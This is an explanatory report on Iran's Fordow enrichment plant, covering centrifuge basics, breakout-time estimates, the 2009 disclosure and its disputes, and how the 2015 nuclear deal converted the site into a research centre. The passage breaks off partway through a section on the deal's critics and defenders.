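# Converting the Fordow enrichment site under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

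## What is Fordow, and how does a centrifuge plant work?

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant is a uranium enrichment site inside a mountain near the city of Qom, Iran. Iran built it in secret and disclosed it in September 2009 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors check nuclear sites. In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with six other countries and the European Union, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Under the deal, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow for 15 years and to turn the plant into a research centre. Iran began enriching there again in 2019, and the United States bombed the site in June 2025.

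### Enrichment

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in weight and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium that is 3 to 5% uranium-235. Some research reactors, including the one in Tehran, use fuel enriched to just under 20%, and anything above 20% counts as highly enriched. Iran has enriched uranium to 60%. Weapon-grade uranium is usually about 90%.

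No simple chemical reaction will separate the two isotopes, so a plant must use the slight difference in their weights. Iran first converts uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas when gently warmed. Operators feed the gas into a centrifuge, in which a cylinder called a rotor spins at very high speed inside a fixed casing. The heavier uranium-238 moves to the outside and the lighter uranium-235 stays nearer the middle, so the machine can draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, descends from an early European design that came to Iran through Pakistan. It is weak and breaks often. About a tenth of IR-1 machines fail each year, and the later IR-2m is at least three times as efficient, according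 to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*.

A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. The richer gas from each stage goes forward to the next, and the poorer gas goes back to the stage before. Enriched product leaves at one end of the cascade and depleted waste, known as tails, leaves at the other.

Operators can also link whole cascades. To make uranium enriched to nearly 20%, Iran fed 3.5% material into one cascade at its pilot plant at Natanz and sent the tails into a second. The second cascade recovered some of the uranium-235 left in the tails, producing material at about 10% that went back into the first. Fordow's cascades also ran in linked pairs. According to the World Nuclear Association, up to 2015 they took in 1,806 kg of UF6 at 3.5% and produced 246 kg at 19.75%. The remaining 1,560 kg or so would therefore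 have been at a little under 1%.

A centrifuge can be used to enrich uranium to different levels. In February 2013, Fordow had 696 centrifuges making 19.75% enriched uranium. In October 2015, it had the same number running, but they were enriching only to 3.5%.

### Separative work and breakout time

Specialists measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of units a task needs depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out, and on how much the isotopes must be separated. A centrifuge's capacity is the number of units it can do in a year. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, a machine with a higher capacity can enrich more uranium to a higher level in less time. In 2014, an IR-1 performed about 0.71 SWU a year at Natanz and 0.87 at Fordow.

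Most of the work comes at the bottom of the scale, which surprises people who read 20% as a fifth of the way to a bomb. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235. To reach 3.5%, a plant has to get rid of 800 atoms of uranium-238, leaving the same seven among 200. Going on to 20% means removing only 165 more, and going from 20% to 90% means removing about 27. (A real plant loses some uranium-235 in its tails and has to start with more.)

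| Share of uranium-235 | Where it occurs | Atoms left, including the seven | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | None |
| 3.5% | Power reactor fuel | 200 | A little over 60% |
| 20% | Research reactor fuel | 35 | About 90% |
| 60% | Highest level Iran has declared | 12 | About 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 8 | All |

The last column uses the standard formula for separative work and assumes that the plant's tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. The World Nuclear Association and the Wisconsin Project also say that uranium enriched to 20% has already had 90% of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Because so little work remains, the Arms Control Association can call 60% uranium nearly weapon grade in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

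Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on how much separative work the country's centrifuges can do and on the uranium they start with. A plant that would need two years to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium would need about nine months if it started with enough 3.5% uranium, or about ten weeks if it started with enough 20% uranium.

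Breakout time does not include the time needed to build the weapon itself. In October 2013 Wendy Sherman, then a senior US State Department official, told a Senate committee that Iran would need as much as a year to produce a nuclear weapon. Producing the uranium alone would have taken two to three months then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. US officials said the 2015 deal lengthened this to a year. Such estimates appear to count only the plants Iran has declared to inspectors, although the Congressional Research Service thought Iran would probably use secret ones.

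### The plant at Fordow

Fordow lies about 20 km north of Qom and about 100 km southwest of Tehran. Its tunnels originally belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The site is hardened, meaning built to survive attack, and Iran said it wanted somewhere to continue enriching if an enemy bombed Natanz.

Most published estimates of Fordow's depth fall between 80 and 90 metres. King's College London's *Can Israel destroy Tehran's nuclear programme* puts it approximately 80 metres beneath solid rock. *The US Strike on Iran's Nuclear Sites*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, gives 80 to 90 metres and also mentions a great deal of reinforced concrete. Scientific American's *Why This Is the Only Bomb That Could Destroy Iran's Nuclear Bunker* gives a headline figure of 300 feet, or about 90 metres. Militarnyi's *Iran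 Places Key Nuclear Sites 800 Meters Deep* takes its much larger figure of 800 metres from an interview that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave to the Financial Times. But Grossi was speaking of Iran's most sensitive facilities in general, and 800 metres is about ten times the other estimates for Fordow.

Fordow has two enrichment halls, or wings, each with room for eight cascades. At 174 centrifuges per cascade, the 16 cascades would hold 2,784, the planned total given in the *Iran Nuclear Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Most accounts round this to 3,000. The 2015 deal let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, which is six cascades.

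A cascade hall needs more than centrifuges. When inspectors first entered the plant in October 2009, it had no centrifuges, but it did have mounting pads for them, header pipes to carry gas to and from the machines, water pipes, electrical cabinets, and the chemical and cold traps that catch UF6 as it leaves the process. None of this equipment was connected yet. A separate utilities building held transformers and water chillers. The IAEA's report on the visit, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), also records Iran's statement that it planned to install only IR-1 machines but could reconfigure the plant for more advanced types.

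Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, is much bigger than Fordow. NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)* puts the design capacity of its two underground halls at 50,000 centrifuges. The first hall has eight units, each with space for 18 cascades of 164 machines, or 2,952 centrifuges. By number of machines, all of Fordow would fit into one of these units. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 15,400 IR-1 centrifuges in the large Natanz plant. In May 2014 the working machines there could do roughly 6,500 SWU a year, compared with 600 at Fordow.

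Fordow's share of Iran's centrifuges had not changed much a decade later. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* counts about 20,600 centrifuges installed in Iran, many of them idle. An estimate in The Independent from June 2025 puts 2,700 at Fordow.

Natanz is also far less protected. Its main centrifuge halls are only eight metres below ground, according to *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022).

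### The IAEA and its inspections

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. It had 179 member states by November 2024, when Grossi welcomed the newest, the Cook Islands, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran joined the treaty in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974.

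Inspectors begin by checking an enrichment plant's design. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the building and its equipment, and inspectors walk through the plant to compare the answers with what is there. At Fordow in 2009, they examined every area, photographed the cascade piping and took environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic particles of uranium. Similar samples from Natanz showed enrichment of up to 4.4%, consistent with the 5% limit Iran had declared for that site.

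Once a plant is running, the inspectors also track how much uranium goes in and comes out. Between November 2008 and October 2009, operators at Natanz fed 10,412 kg of UF6 into the cascades and took out 814 kg of low-enriched product and 9,080 kg of tails and other waste. The inspectors attributed the remaining 518 kg mainly to gas still in the cold traps and judged the amount compatible with the plant's design. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. They can also inspect without notice, and did so 31 times at the main Natanz plant between March 2007 and November 2009.

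All of this depends on inspectors knowing about the site and being able to enter it. Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### The 2015 deal

Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed the JCPOA on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection, and in return the other parties and the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions they had imposed over the programme. The main numerical caps on enrichment limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years, to enrichment of no more than 3.67% for 15 years, and to a stockpile of 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. A separate rule barred uranium enrichment at Fordow for 15 years. Iran also had to remove the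 core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons. A Joint Commission of the participants oversaw the deal and settled disputes. The nuclear limits took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps.

### Timeline

- **2006:** Satellite images show building work resuming at Fordow; Iran dates the start of the plant to 2007.
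- **21 September 2009:** Iran tells the IAEA about the plant.
- **December 2011:** Iran begins enriching uranium at Fordow.
- **20 January 2014:** An interim agreement takes effect, and Iran stops enriching to 20%.
- **14 July 2015:** Iran and the other participants agree the JCPOA.
- **16 January 2016:** Implementation Day.
- **8 May 2018:** The United States announces its withdrawal from the deal.
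- **November 2019:** Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow.
- **22 June 2025:** US aircraft bomb Fordow (21 June in Washington).
- **28 February 2026:** Israel and the United States begin a new military campaign against Iran, by the date in Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026).
- **13 November 2026:** Reuters reports that inspectors have still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025.

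## Why did this site cause more alarm than the larger plant at Natanz?

On 2 November 2009 the IAEA counted 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz, 3,936 of them enriching uranium, while Fordow was still an empty hall with room for about 3,000. But inspectors had been visiting Natanz since 2003, and Iran could hardly have made weapon-grade uranium there without their noticing. If Iran had expelled them, other governments would have assumed that it was making a bomb. A US official gave this reasoning in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), and said the "obvious option" for a government that wanted a bomb was a second underground plant that nobody knew about.

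### The disclosure

Western intelligence agencies knew about the tunnels near Qom for years before they agreed what the tunnels were for. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Israel called the location an enigma site. Satellite images from late 2007 led one of the four to suspect a nuclear use. Early in 2009 they learned that Iran was installing centrifuge equipment, such as cascade piping, which gave them high confidence that the site was an enrichment plant. US officials said they had waited because a tunnel in early construction could have had many uses.

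That summer the American, British and French governments began preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA, but Iran wrote to the agency first. Its letter, sent on Monday 21 September, said it had decided to build "a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", which would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. The letter was so vague that US officials, in talking points titled *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, could say only that they had "reason to believe" it meant the site near Qom. They suspected Iran had learned that its secret was about to be revealed. On Thursday American, British and French intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna, and on Friday the three countries' leaders publicly disclosed the site at a summit in Pittsburgh.

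In statements published by the White House as *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Barack Obama said that the plant's size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program". Nicolas Sarkozy gave Iran until December to change course or face sanctions, and Gordon Brown accused it of "serial deception".

Brown's phrase also referred to Natanz, which Iran had built in secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. After the discovery of a second secret plant, the IAEA said it was less confident that there was no third. Iran answered that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. Ivan Oelrich, an analyst in Washington, thought this assurance was valuable because Iran would find it almost impossible to explain away another secret plant. He wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* that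 his co-author, Ivanka Barzashka, was more sceptical because Iran had its own view of when it had to declare a plant.

### The dispute over Code 3.1

Countries under IAEA safeguards agree practical arrangements with the agency, one of which, Code 3.1, sets the deadline for submitting the design of a new nuclear plant. The deadline was originally 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a modified version, which requires a preliminary design as soon as the government decides to build. On 29 March 2007 Iran went back to the 180-day rule, and the IAEA objected, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025).

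The two versions of the rule set very different deadlines for reporting Fordow. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so the old rule would not have required a report until at least the middle of 2010. Under that reading, Iran had reported the plant early, and it presented its letter as cooperation beyond its legal obligations. It also told the IAEA that construction had begun only in the second half of 2007, after it had returned to the old rule.

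The IAEA held that a country could not drop the modified code on its own, so Iran was still bound by it and should have reported the plant in 2007 even if Iran's dates were right. US officials added that the argument over 2007 made no difference, because Iran had started building earlier, during a period when both sides agreed that the code applied. The IAEA had satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments had also told it that design work on the plant began in 2006.

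The American argument depends on when the site became an enrichment plant, which pictures of tunnelling cannot show. Iran said it had dug the tunnels as a general shelter and handed them to its atomic energy organisation in 2007. The IAEA's argument is stronger because it holds whichever date is correct. If a government could leave the modified code whenever it liked, it could do so just before starting a plant it wanted to hide.

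On 27 November 2009 the IAEA's board passed a resolution urging Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and history, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reported. Regardless of what Code 3.1 required, Iran was also violating the UN Security Council's demand, in place since 2006, that it suspend all work related to enrichment.

### The argument from size

US officials also argued that the number of centrifuges showed Fordow was meant for making weapons material. A plant that fuels power stations has to be very large. Iran planned 54,000 centrifuges at Natanz to fuel its power station at Bushehr, according to *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, which the US government prepared for the disclosure. Fordow would have 3,000. A bomb needs only 15 to 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, and the officials said that 3,000 centrifuges were the right number to make enough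 for "a bomb or two a year".

Simple arithmetic confirms the point about reactor fuel. In Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich used the IAEA's records of uranium entering and leaving Natanz to calculate that an IR-1 actually produced 0.44 SWU a year, a fraction of most earlier estimates. At that rate, 3,000 machines would produce about 1,320 SWU a year and take close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for a large reactor. Machines with three times the output would still take about 30 years.

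Analysts disagreed much more about how useful Fordow would be for making bombs. By Barzashka and Oelrich's figures, the plant would need over 3.4 years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, or one year from reactor-grade uranium. They concluded that it was also too small for a weapons programme, because inspectors would notice the missing uranium long before Iran had enough material for its first bomb. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that the plant would take two years per bomb at the centrifuges' existing rate, and that Iran would have to quadruple that rate to match the US projection.

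Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, thought such estimates were far too slow. They pointed out that the IAEA's count of working centrifuges at Natanz included many that were broken or idle, so dividing the plant's output by that count understated each working machine's output. Between June and October 2009, the number of machines listed as enriching fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, yet daily output stayed at 2.75 kg. Albright and Brannan assumed 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per machine, which would give Fordow 12 to 14 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a year, almost enough for a crude bomb. They expected new machines to perform better.

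They were closer to the centrifuges' actual performance. By 2014 each IR-1 at Fordow produced 0.87 SWU a year, about twice Barzashka and Oelrich's figure. At that rate, 3,000 of them would need about 20 months to do the work that Barzashka and Oelrich allowed for one bomb, or about a year on Albright and Brannan's assumptions, which include a smaller bomb. One bomb every year or two is a fair estimate for a plant starting with natural uranium. Making two bombs a year would have required better centrifuges or uranium already enriched elsewhere.

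None of this proves what Iran intended. In the *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, US officials declined to say whether Iran meant to make highly enriched uranium at Fordow, and named centrifuge research as another possible use. They also repeated the intelligence agencies' judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Obama's public statement went further than the Q&A. A plant that makes no commercial sense is not necessarily military. Barzashka and Oelrich noted that Natanz was uncommercial too, since Iran could have bought enrichment abroad for less.

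### Iran's explanation

Iran told the IAEA in October 2009 that Fordow was a reserve for Natanz. Other countries were threatening to bomb the larger plant, so the atomic energy organisation had asked for one of the protected sites that Iran was preparing for various state bodies. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA at the time, called Fordow "nothing to be worried about" and described it as a bunker for protecting things if Natanz was bombed. (He also told the agency's board that Iran had reported the plant too late.)

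The threats were real, and a mountain is a sensible place for a reserve plant. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges could have replaced three-quarters of those enriching at Natanz in November 2009, but less than 6% of the 54,000 that Iran planned to install there. A reserve of this size could have kept the programme going and its engineers in practice, but it could not have enriched enough uranium to keep a power station running.

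The secrecy is harder to explain. A plant deep enough to survive bombing has less need to be hidden, and a hidden plant cannot deter an attack on Natanz. Some Iranian sources claimed that places like Fordow would deter an attack by making it pointless. Barzashka and Oelrich argued that Iran's enemies were threatening Natanz because it could make bomb material, so an attack would be pointless only if the backup plant could make it too. Even a government with peaceful aims would then have designed its backup plant to be capable of making bomb material.

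Some analysts thought Fordow made most sense as one of several similar plants. Within days of their first article on the subject, Iran announced that it would build ten more.

### The archive that Israel seized

In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages of documents, and 55,000 files on CDs, from a warehouse in Tehran. The material describes the Amad Plan, Iran's programme to build five nuclear weapons. Iran stopped the programme, at least in its full form, in 2003. In May 2018 the Institute for Science and International Security matched a drawing from this material to Fordow's tunnel entrances. Albright, Pabian and Stricker wrote their longer study for the same institute.

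According to Albright and colleagues, Iran's military called the plant Al Ghadir and planned to make weapon-grade uranium there. A draft agreement, which Israeli officials date to about 2001, would have transferred responsibility for enriching uranium from 3% to over 90% from the atomic energy organisation to the defence ministry. Israeli officials also described a document that put the plant's output at about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. An early floor plan shows 18 cascades, with roughly 3,000 centrifuges in total, arranged in groups of six, six, four and two. The decreasing group sizes would suit a plant that enriched uranium in steps to 20%, 60% and 90%, because each step has less material to process.

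If the documents are genuine, they explain why Fordow was so small. Another plant would have done the first and largest part of the enrichment, and starting with that plant's 3% enriched uranium would have roughly tripled Fordow's output. But once inspectors were at Natanz, Iran would have had to take the uranium while they were monitoring it or buy it secretly abroad. Albright and colleagues consider both possibilities but cannot say which Iran intended.

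Whether Fordow still had this purpose in 2009 is less clear, because the archive does not cover the plant after 2003. For the later period, Albright and colleagues rely on what inspectors saw on their first visit. In one hall, the piping suited low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were tearing out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the tanks of UF6. Some inspectors suspected the Iranians were hiding a design for making weapon-grade uranium. Tanks of highly enriched uranium have to be small to avoid an accidental chain reaction, so a hall built for them would have been too cramped for the larger tanks of a civilian plant.

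The IAEA mentioned none of this in its public report, which found that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted. A government has also presented a drawing, reportedly from 2007, of cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have prepared it as a cover story, which is possible, though the same could be said of almost any document in Iran's favour.

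Iran denies that the archive is real and maintains that Fordow was only ever meant for low-enriched uranium. Its UN mission called it "laughably absurd" to think that Iran would leave sensitive files in "some random warehouse". *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes a Harvard group's visit to Israel in January 2019 to see some of the papers. The group could not authenticate the documents, none of them read Farsi, and Israeli officials chose what to show them. They still found the case for the archive convincing because the material was so detailed and fitted so well with what was already public. On this evidence, Fordow probably began as part of a weapons programme, but its purpose by 2009 remains uncertain.

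### Enrichment to 20%

After 2009 Iran kept changing its account of what Fordow was for. Its first declaration to the IAEA described 16 cascades enriching uranium to no more than 5%. In September 2010 it reduced the number to eight and set aside the second hall for research on newer centrifuges. In June 2011 it said the eight cascades would enrich to 20%, and a fourth declaration, by early 2012, listed the plant's purpose as producing both 3.5% and 19.75% uranium. Iran said it needed the 19.75% material to fuel reactors that make medical isotopes. It was already producing some at Natanz and reportedly planned to stop there once Fordow had tripled production capacity, but it kept producing the material at both sites.

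Enrichment at Fordow began in December 2011. By the end of 2013 Iran had installed about 2,700 IR-1 centrifuges in the two halls, according to the IAEA reports that Albright and colleagues cite. Only 696 of them, or four cascades, were running.

The 2,000 idle centrifuges mattered because uranium enriched to 20% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. With enough of it as feed, and at the rate the IR-1s reached in 2014, the 696 working centrifuges would have needed almost nine months to make enough for one bomb, while all 2,700 would have needed about ten weeks. Inspectors were visiting the plant by then and would probably have noticed, but other governments would have had only those ten weeks to respond.

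### The "zone of immunity"

Israel had bombs that could threaten the shallow halls at Natanz, but none that could reach Fordow under 80 or 90 metres of rock. From late 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity", in which so much of its programme would be spread out and protected that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. Iran could reach that point just by continuing to fill Fordow with centrifuges, without deciding to build a bomb.

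This gave Israel a deadline that the United States did not share. American bombers could carry much heavier weapons, and the Obama administration wanted to use the extra time for sanctions and talks. If Israel waited, it would have to trust the United States to act after Israel's own chance to strike had passed.

Fordow was never completely immune to attack. Albright and Brannan pointed out in 2009 that an attacker would probably bomb the tunnel entrances even if the halls survived. That would cut off the plant for a while, but Iran could dig its way back to working centrifuges. The designers seem to have expected such an attack, since the drawings in the seized archive include traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris.

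The American weapon for such targets is the GBU-57, a bomb of about 13,600 kg that only the B-2 bomber carries in service. The United States tested its warhead in 2007, before the world knew about Fordow, but the plant later influenced the bomb's development. After US aircraft dropped the bomb there in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, said that a Pentagon specialist had begun studying the site in 2009. The specialist and a colleague found that the United States had no weapon able to destroy it, and then helped develop the GBU-57. Even that bomb might not have been enough at first. Its penetration depth is usually given as about 60 metres, and in early 2012, weeks after enrichment began at Fordow, the Pentagon was asking Congress for money to improve it.

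## Why was Fordow converted and not closed?

Fordow was converted because Iran refused to close it and the other governments decided they could accept the plant if it held no uranium. The United States had been pressing Iran to close it since the spring of 2012. Obama said in *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Saban Forum* (2013) that Iran did not need an "underground, fortified facility like Fordo" to have a peaceful nuclear programme. The deal he accepted in July 2015 left the plant open, with more than a third of its centrifuges still inside.

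### The demand for closure

In April 2012, four months after enrichment began at Fordow, American and European diplomats said they would open new talks by demanding that Iran close the plant immediately. Dismantling would come in a second stage, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Obama administration defines demands for talks with Iran* (2012). The diplomats also wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium to 20% and send its existing 20% stock abroad. Iran had made only about 100 kg, less than it needed for one bomb, but planned to increase production sharply.

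Israel had lobbied for these terms. Inter Press Service reported that Ehud Barak met American and European officials in late March to press for Fordow's closure. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely and "dismantle the underground bunker", according to Common Dreams (2012).

The six powers negotiating with Iran proposed in Baghdad in May, and again in Moscow in June, that it stop enriching uranium to 20%, shut Fordow and ship its 20% enriched uranium out of the country. BASIC, a security think tank, summed up the proposal as "stop, shut, ship". In return the six offered fuel for the Tehran research reactor, help with nuclear safety and spare parts for civilian aircraft, but they did not offer to lift sanctions.

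Accounts differ on what "shut" meant. The Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* says Iran would have had to shut down the plant. The association's report on the Moscow talks, *Iran, P5+1 Move to Technical Talks* (the P5+1 are the six powers), mentions only a halt to enrichment there, while BASIC describes a suspension of all activity. Forty-four US senators wanted the strictest version. Before the Moscow talks, they wrote to Obama that shutting Fordow was one of the "absolute minimum steps" Iran had to take for negotiations to continue.

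Iran would have given up its best-protected plant in exchange for reactor fuel and aircraft parts. Before the Moscow meeting, the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, thought Iran was unlikely to agree because it had no other installation that could withstand an Israeli strike.

The six powers softened the offer in February 2013. The Arms Control Association's *P5+1 Package Seeks Transparency in Iran* reported that Iran would now suspend operations at Fordow and might be allowed to enrich there again later. Iran could also keep some of its 20% uranium and would get relief from sanctions on gold and petrochemicals. In April Iran offered instead to stop installing centrifuges at Fordow and suspend enrichment to 20% in return for the removal of all sanctions. The negotiators left without setting a date for another meeting.

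### Why Iran refused

Iranian officials defended Fordow as a shelter. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said there was "no justification" for closing it, according to Reuters' *Iran Says "no justification" to close nuclear bunker site* (2012). In a longer version of the interview in Arab News, he said Iran had spent a lot of money and time on a safe place, and asked why it should close one that was under IAEA control.

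IAEA inspections addressed the concern about secrecy, but a mountain that could protect a peaceful plant from an unprovoked attack would protect a weapons plant just as well.

Alaeddin Boroujerdi, who chaired the Iranian parliament's national security committee, opposed closing Fordow and said that doing so would mean supporting Israel, according to WBUR's *Lawmaker* (2013). The Jerusalem Post's *MP Iran will never shut down Fordow enrichment plant* reports that he also called it a "national duty" to be able to defend nuclear sites against an enemy.

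Closing a plant on foreign orders would also have looked like giving up the right to enrich uranium, which Iran claimed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Obama did not recognise that right, but he said at the Saban Forum that even Iranian moderates could not simply give in and would need a "dignified resolution".

### From a freeze to a research centre

Hassan Rouhani, who favoured a negotiated settlement, won Iran's presidential election in June 2013. That October his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, presented a new plan to the six powers in Geneva. *Breaking Down What Iran Is Really Putting on the Table*, an article in The Forward based on unconfirmed leaks, reported that Zarif offered to suspend enrichment at Fordow, turn the plant into a research centre and let inspectors confirm the change. If the leaks were accurate, Iran proposed converting Fordow almost two years before the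 final deal.

Zarif's offer was consistent with what other Iranian officials were saying at home, because making Fordow a research centre would neither close nor dismantle it. Boroujerdi declared the same month that Fordow was a red line and would "definitely not be closed", as Millennium Post's *Uranium enrichment facility to not close down* (2013) reported. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation ruled out dismantling it, according to the Critical Threats Project (2013).

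The interim agreement of 24 November 2013, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), postponed the decision. It froze Fordow roughly as it was for six months:

- The four working cascades could enrich uranium to no more than 5%.
- Iran could not feed UF6 into the other 12 cascades.
- It could not connect cascades to one another, as it had done to reach 20%.
- It could replace broken centrifuges only with machines of the same type.
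- Inspectors could come every day to check surveillance records.

Iran also agreed to dilute part of its 20% uranium and to keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel, a form that centrifuges cannot use. The plant kept running and lost none of its equipment, so Iran could have quickly reversed the freeze at Fordow, but it did not. The IAEA (2015) confirmed that Iran had not enriched above 5% or linked cascades at any declared site since January 2014. By then the parties had extended the freeze twice, to the end of June 2015.

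The agreement also required a final deal to cover where Iran could enrich. The six powers could therefore pursue a ban on enrichment at Fordow without insisting that the site close. Two weeks later, Obama said he would gladly have Iran give up "every single nut and bolt" of its nuclear programme, but that this was not an available option. He put the chance of reaching an acceptable final deal at no better than even.

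By March 2015 the negotiators were discussing how many centrifuges could stay at Fordow. AP reported that the United States was considering letting Iran run several hundred there, without uranium, in exchange for limits on centrifuges and research elsewhere. Iran would have to run fewer centrifuges at Natanz, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The Tower, a website critical of the talks, cited reports that the request had come suddenly from Zarif.

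### One framework, two summaries

In Lausanne, Switzerland, on 2 April 2015, the negotiators announced a framework for the final deal. Zarif and Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, read out the only text that both sides had agreed, *Joint Statement by EU High Representative Federica Mogherini and Iranian Foreign Minister* (Mogherini and Zarif, 2015). Under it, Fordow would be "converted from an enrichment site into a nuclear, physics and technology centre" and would hold no fissile material. Natanz would be Iran's only enrichment plant.

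Supporters of each side could then read a longer summary. The American one is the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Iranian one is available in English as *Translation of Iranian Fact Sheet on the Nuclear Negotiations*, from Harvard's Belfer Center.

| Subject | American summary | Iranian summary |
|---|---|---|
| New use | Nuclear, physics and technology research centre | Advanced nuclear and physics research centre |
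| Enrichment at Fordow | None for at least 15 years, and no enrichment research | No mention of a ban; nuclear activities at every site "will continue" |
| Fissile material | None for 15 years | No mention |
| Centrifuges | Almost two-thirds removed; the rest will not enrich uranium | More than 1,000 kept, with two cascades operating |
| Stable isotopes | No mention | Half the site for isotopes and nuclear research, with foreign help |
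| Inspection of Fordow | Regular access, with all centrifuges under IAEA monitoring | No mention |

The numbers are consistent. Fordow had about 2,700 centrifuges, so removing almost two-thirds would leave just over 1,000. Under the American summary, Iran could have 6,104 centrifuges in total, 5,060 of them enriching uranium. The other 1,044 match the number that stayed at Fordow.

The two versions differ mainly in what they omit. The American version doesn't mention that some of the centrifuges at Fordow would keep spinning, and the Iranian version leaves out that they would spin without uranium.

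The official status of the Iranian summary is in some doubt. The Fars news agency published it in Persian and attributed it to the foreign ministry, but the ministry did not refer to it, according to MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media. Soon afterwards, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said an Iranian fact sheet was ready and awaiting release, according to Tasnim's *Iran’s Fact Sheet on Lausanne Statement Ready*.

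Hibbs (2015), in *Same Framework Agreement Fact Sheet for the United States and Iran?*, warned that the American summary might not match what the Iranians thought they had agreed. An Iranian leader quoted by The Tower complained that most of it "contradicted reality". Samore (2015), in *Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal*, attributed the differences between the two sides' accounts to "political spin" and to issues that the negotiators had not yet resolved. Political spin seems the better explanation for the differences over Fordow, because the final text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), contains both the American ban on enrichment and the two spinning cascades from the Iranian version.

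### What each side gained from "converted"

For the United States, conversion meant that Iran would not enrich uranium at the plant that was hardest to bomb. A U.S. State Department text on the framework described it as a halt to "all uranium enrichment, period". The Obama administration could say this met the purpose of its 2012 demand to close Fordow, although the plant would still exist.

Iran kept the tunnels, six cascades and their supporting equipment. The section on enrichment in the Iranian summary began with a promise that no nuclear facility would be "stopped, shut down, or suspended". The Iranian government had called Fordow a red line, and it could say that it had not backed down. It could also expect foreign scientists to work at a site that their governments had wanted closed. If the deal collapsed, Iran would still have a protected place to enrich uranium.

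This last benefit was the one that worried the deal's opponents.

### Critics and defenders

Unnamed experts quoted in Jahn and Lee's *Iran Deal May Permit Centrifuges at Fortified Fordo Site* said the centrifuges left at Fordow could quickly go back to enriching uranium. The White House answered that Iran would remove most of the machines and all of the fissile material, and that the IAEA would monitor whatever stayed.

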